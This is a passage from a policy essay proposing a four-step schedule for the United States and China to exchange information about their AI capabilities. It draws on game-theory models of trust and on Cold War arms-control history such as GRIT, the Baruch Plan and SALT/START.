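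The stakes must not rise too quickly, though. In *Starting small in project choice*, Hua and Watson (2022) model one player who sets the stakes, from 0 to 1, and another who chooses whether to cooperate or betray. Cooperation pays each of them an amount equal to the stakes. Betrayal pays the second player x times the stakes and ends the relationship. If the discount factor δ is 0.9 and the stakes stay at 1, lasting cooperation is worth 10 to the second player, so if x is 15, that player will betray eventually. The first player wants the betrayal to happen while the stakes are low. But if the stakes were about to jump from 0.1 to 1, the second player would wait, because betrayal would pay 1.5 now and 15 in the next period. The second player would betray immediately only if the stakes were rising by less than about 4% a period.

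The sensitivity of the disclosures in a four-step exchange of secrets would almost certainly rise faster than that. A dishonest state could make the minor disclosures, collect its rival's information and quit before the major one, so its early good behaviour would prove little. *The Purposes of Arms Control* points out that states often use arms negotiations to pursue their own competitive aims.

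Information is also hard to sell. *Conditional Recall* (2025) gives the example of someone offering the KGB a list of American agents. The KGB won't pay for names it can't check, and once it has read them it has no need to pay. In *Selling Information* (2016), Hörner and Skrzypacz show that a seller may do best to give some of the information away at the start and sell the rest bit by bit. The seller still gets only part of what the information is worth, unless a third party helps.

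A leading state could copy this approach by making its first disclosure unconditionally and asking for something in return for each later one. An independent evaluator or third country could examine the evidence and confirm that it was worth having before either state handed anything over.

### Osgood's unilateral steps

In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to begin without negotiating, which he called GRIT (graduated reciprocation in tension reduction). One side announces and takes a series of small conciliatory steps, and invites the other to respond however it chooses. According to the rules that Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes from the book, the steps should become riskier only as the opponent responds, but they should continue for a considerable time even if the opponent doesn't respond at once.

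President Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as the Soviet Union didn't either. Five days later Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and the two countries soon agreed to set up a hotline. That summer they signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. But the thaw slowed in the autumn. West Germany objected, an American election was approaching, and the Soviet Union had begun to offer initiatives of its own, which Washington felt pressed to answer.

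Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties*, compare Kennedy's offer with other unilateral steps during the Cold War and conclude that "conditional reciprocity" worked best, meaning that a state says what it will do and exactly what it wants in return. Kennedy did this when he halted testing. Khrushchev set no such condition when he cut his armed forces by more than two million men between 1953 and 1961, and the Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda. Unconditional steps did better at the end of the Cold War, but by then relations were already much better. In September 1991 President Bush announced the withdrawal of thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev followed in October.

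Most of these steps were reversible. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests in 1961 after a moratorium of almost three years, and the United States soon did the same. A state that regrets revealing its AI capabilities can't undo the disclosure, so it has more reason to keep its first unilateral step small.

Even a successful series of small steps may not lead to a large one. Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of trust between states whom Bidgood quotes, objects that nothing in GRIT ensures a state will remain trustworthy when the stakes are higher and it has more to gain from opportunism. Much the same difficulty arises in Hua and Watson's model.

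### A four-step schedule

The United States and China could start by disclosing old information and work towards disclosing their current distance from AGI. In this illustrative schedule, the United States is the leader.

| Step | What the leader risks | What the laggard risks | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Past capabilities: what each state's best system could do a year ago, released or not | Its rival learns how far its internal models were ahead of its public ones | It confirms that it was behind | Leader |
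| 2. Computing capacity: total chips and power | It helps a saboteur judge how much damage would matter | It shows how badly export controls are hurting it | Laggard |
| 3. Evaluation results: which broad band its best current system falls in | Its rival learns roughly how strong it is now | It loses leverage, or reveals that it is catching up | Both together |
| 4. Current distance from AGI | It gives its rival a deadline | It confirms that the leader can afford to wait | Both together |

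The United States should go first because it has more to reveal, and sharing a year-old result is a fairly low-risk way to show good faith. An American company could let Chinese experts test an old model that it never released. Washington could offer this as an Osgood step, before China had promised anything. China would give up little by reciprocating, since its open-weight models already show most of what its companies could do a year ago.

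China would go first at the second step, in return for the American demonstration. Since Washington could use the Chinese figures to tighten export controls, Beijing would want the American figures immediately afterwards, and perhaps a promise about controls. Both states could declare totals without giving the addresses of their data centres. American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar problem with mobile missiles, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Mobility protected the missiles from attack but made them hard to count, and a counting method that made them easy to destroy would have defeated the purpose of making them mobile.

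At the third step, both states would run the same tests and report at the same time. They might say only whether their best system's time horizon was under 10 hours, between 10 and 100, or above 100. At the current pace, the middle band covers about a year of progress, which leaves plenty of uncertainty. But a leader could report results from a weaker system than its best one, so a low result would mean little unless inspectors had gained some access during the first two steps.

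The fourth step is the most dangerous, especially for the leader. Suppose the leader would lose 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 from the four disclosures. With δ at 0.9, it will complete the last step only if the benefits that follow are worth at least 5.6. If the schedule ended after the third step, benefits of 2.2 would be enough for it to finish.

The leader may also value future benefits less as it gets closer to AGI. If it sees an even chance of crossing the threshold before the benefits arrive, and expects not to need them after that, its δ is effectively halved to 0.45. It would then want benefits worth 11.1 to complete the last step. A promise of future cooperation is therefore least effective near the threshold, when the laggard most wants to know how long it has left.

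The two states should probably plan to stop after the third step and add the fourth, telling each other how far they are from AGI, only if both still appear to be years away. In that case, the fourth step is fairly harmless and could even come earlier. Close to AGI, the leader would have good reason to stop before the fourth step, and the laggard would probably take the refusal as a sign that AGI was near.

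### What lasts and what goes out of date

A state that discovers cheating can stop disclosing, but its rival keeps everything it has learned and can pass it on. *Reselling Information* (2020) finds that the price of information falls to zero once a single buyer has it, because the buyer can sell it too. China might likewise pass an American disclosure to Russia, and the United States could then no longer offer Russia that information in a separate exchange.

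Some information remains dangerous for much longer than the rest. A list of the foreign parts that a country's data centres can't do without could help a rival for years, whereas test results soon go out of date. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, they grow about tenfold in a year. By the time it was replaced, an annual declaration would describe a system with about a tenth of the current time horizon, compared with 56% for a quarterly declaration and 82% for a monthly one.

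A year-old result isn't entirely safe to disclose, because a rival could update it by assuming that progress had continued at the usual rate. But the updated figure may be badly wrong. If the doubling time had fallen to 2.4 months without the rival's knowledge, a system would have improved 32-fold over the year, and a rival that assumed tenfold growth would underestimate it by a factor of about three. More frequent declarations would reduce this error but, like frequent reports of bands, would reveal more about timing.

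Declarations go out of date, so each state has a reason to keep exchanging them. A state that cheats this quarter loses next quarter's figures, which may be worth more than the ones it already has. Regular updates could therefore provide some of the later benefits that make the last step possible, as long as neither state expects to cross the threshold before the next update.

### The Baruch Plan

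In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for controlling them. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mining, and inspect all other nuclear work. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only once the control system was working.

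The Soviet Union was to open its mines and nuclear sites while the United States still had its bombs. Inspectors would have learned how far behind the Soviet Union was and where an attack would do most damage. If Washington had then decided that the controls weren't good enough and kept its weapons, Moscow could have expelled the inspectors, but they would still have known what they had seen. The largest concession, giving up the American bombs, came last, when the Soviet Union would have had little left to offer that Washington would lose by breaking its promise.

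Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. His plan would have required the United States to give up its lead before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

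The two countries could have alternated smaller steps, with the United States dismantling a few bombs each time the Soviet Union opened a group of sites. But the United States had only about nine bombs in 1946, so each was a large part of its arsenal, and dismantling them openly would have shown how few there were. In August 1945, Stalin had also ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he might not have abandoned it on any schedule. The failure therefore doesn't prove that a better order would have worked, but it suggests that a laggard will be reluctant to make irreversible disclosures in return for a promise from the leader, which is why the United States would start the schedule above.

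### From SALT to START

The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969. The Soviet delegation would not supply figures for its forces, so the negotiators worked with American estimates. Soviet officials kept military secrets even from their own diplomats. In a record held by the National Security Archive, one participant recalls that not even senior ambassadors knew their country's military doctrine.

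The 1972 SALT I agreements relied on "national technical means", mainly satellites, to detect cheating. According to SIPRI's *Verification*, the phrase first appeared in that year's treaty on missile defences. The Soviet Union did not supply its own figures until SALT II. On 18 June 1979, the two governments signed a list of their forces, in which the United States declared 1,054 ICBM launchers (Federation of American Scientists, 1979).

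The INF Treaty of 1987 and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 went much further, requiring detailed exchanges of data. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that treaties since the 1980s have also required notifications, and inspections to confirm what each side declares.

One explanation for the change is that the Soviet Union was no longer behind. According to Russian Life (2007), it had about 1,000 ICBMs when SALT I began and 1,500 by the end, more than the United States. The Pentagon's OSD Historical Office agrees that the Soviet build-up had ended American superiority by May 1972. In November 1974 the two countries accepted equal limits of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. A Soviet declaration would no longer reveal weakness,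 and equal limits required both sides to agree on a count.

Washington also had almost two decades of satellite photographs by 1979, so a declaration of launcher numbers that year mostly confirmed what it already knew. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* reports that experts believed better satellites had made secrecy much less valuable to the Soviet military.

The Soviet Union remained guarded about what satellites couldn't see. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, an American negotiator complains that the Soviets promised not to encrypt missile-test data covered by SALT II, then refused to let the treaty cover the data the Americans wanted. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) reports that the Soviets later encrypted data they were supposed to share. It also notes that the two countries still went on to negotiate the INF Treaty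 and START, so one violation doesn't have to end a series of exchanges.

Rough parity and satellite surveillance can't fully explain why the Soviet Union disclosed its numbers. Both were in place by 1972, when it still withheld its figures, and neither changed much between SALT II and the INF Treaty. Egel and Vaynman note that Soviet leaders had feared that openness would make their own citizens doubt the system, and that they came to see less need for secrecy in the mid-1980s. This helped them accept intrusive inspections.

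Parity may not always have been necessary. During SALT I, some American delegates wanted to ban tests of missiles with several independently targeted warheads. The United States had tested such missiles and the Soviet Union had not, so a ban would have left the Soviet Union behind. A delegate told the broadcaster WGBH that senior Soviet officials later said their government would probably have accepted the ban. Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, doubted it, and the Americans never tried to find out.

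The historical record gives some support to disclosing first what the rival can already estimate. China is closer to parity in AI than the Soviet Union was in nuclear weapons in 1946. But Beijing can't examine unreleased American models the way Washington counted Soviet silos. Demonstrating an old unreleased model would therefore reveal more than the figures the Soviets disclosed in 1979, and Washington might reasonably ask for more in return.

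AI declarations would also need updating much more often than nuclear ones. The American ICBM force was the same size in 1979 as in 1967. The SALT II provision reproduced in Law Insider's *Agreed Statement* called for a joint commission to update the figures at its regular sessions. START required new data every six months. On a six-month schedule, a declared AI time horizon would be less than a third of the true one by the time the next declaration was due.
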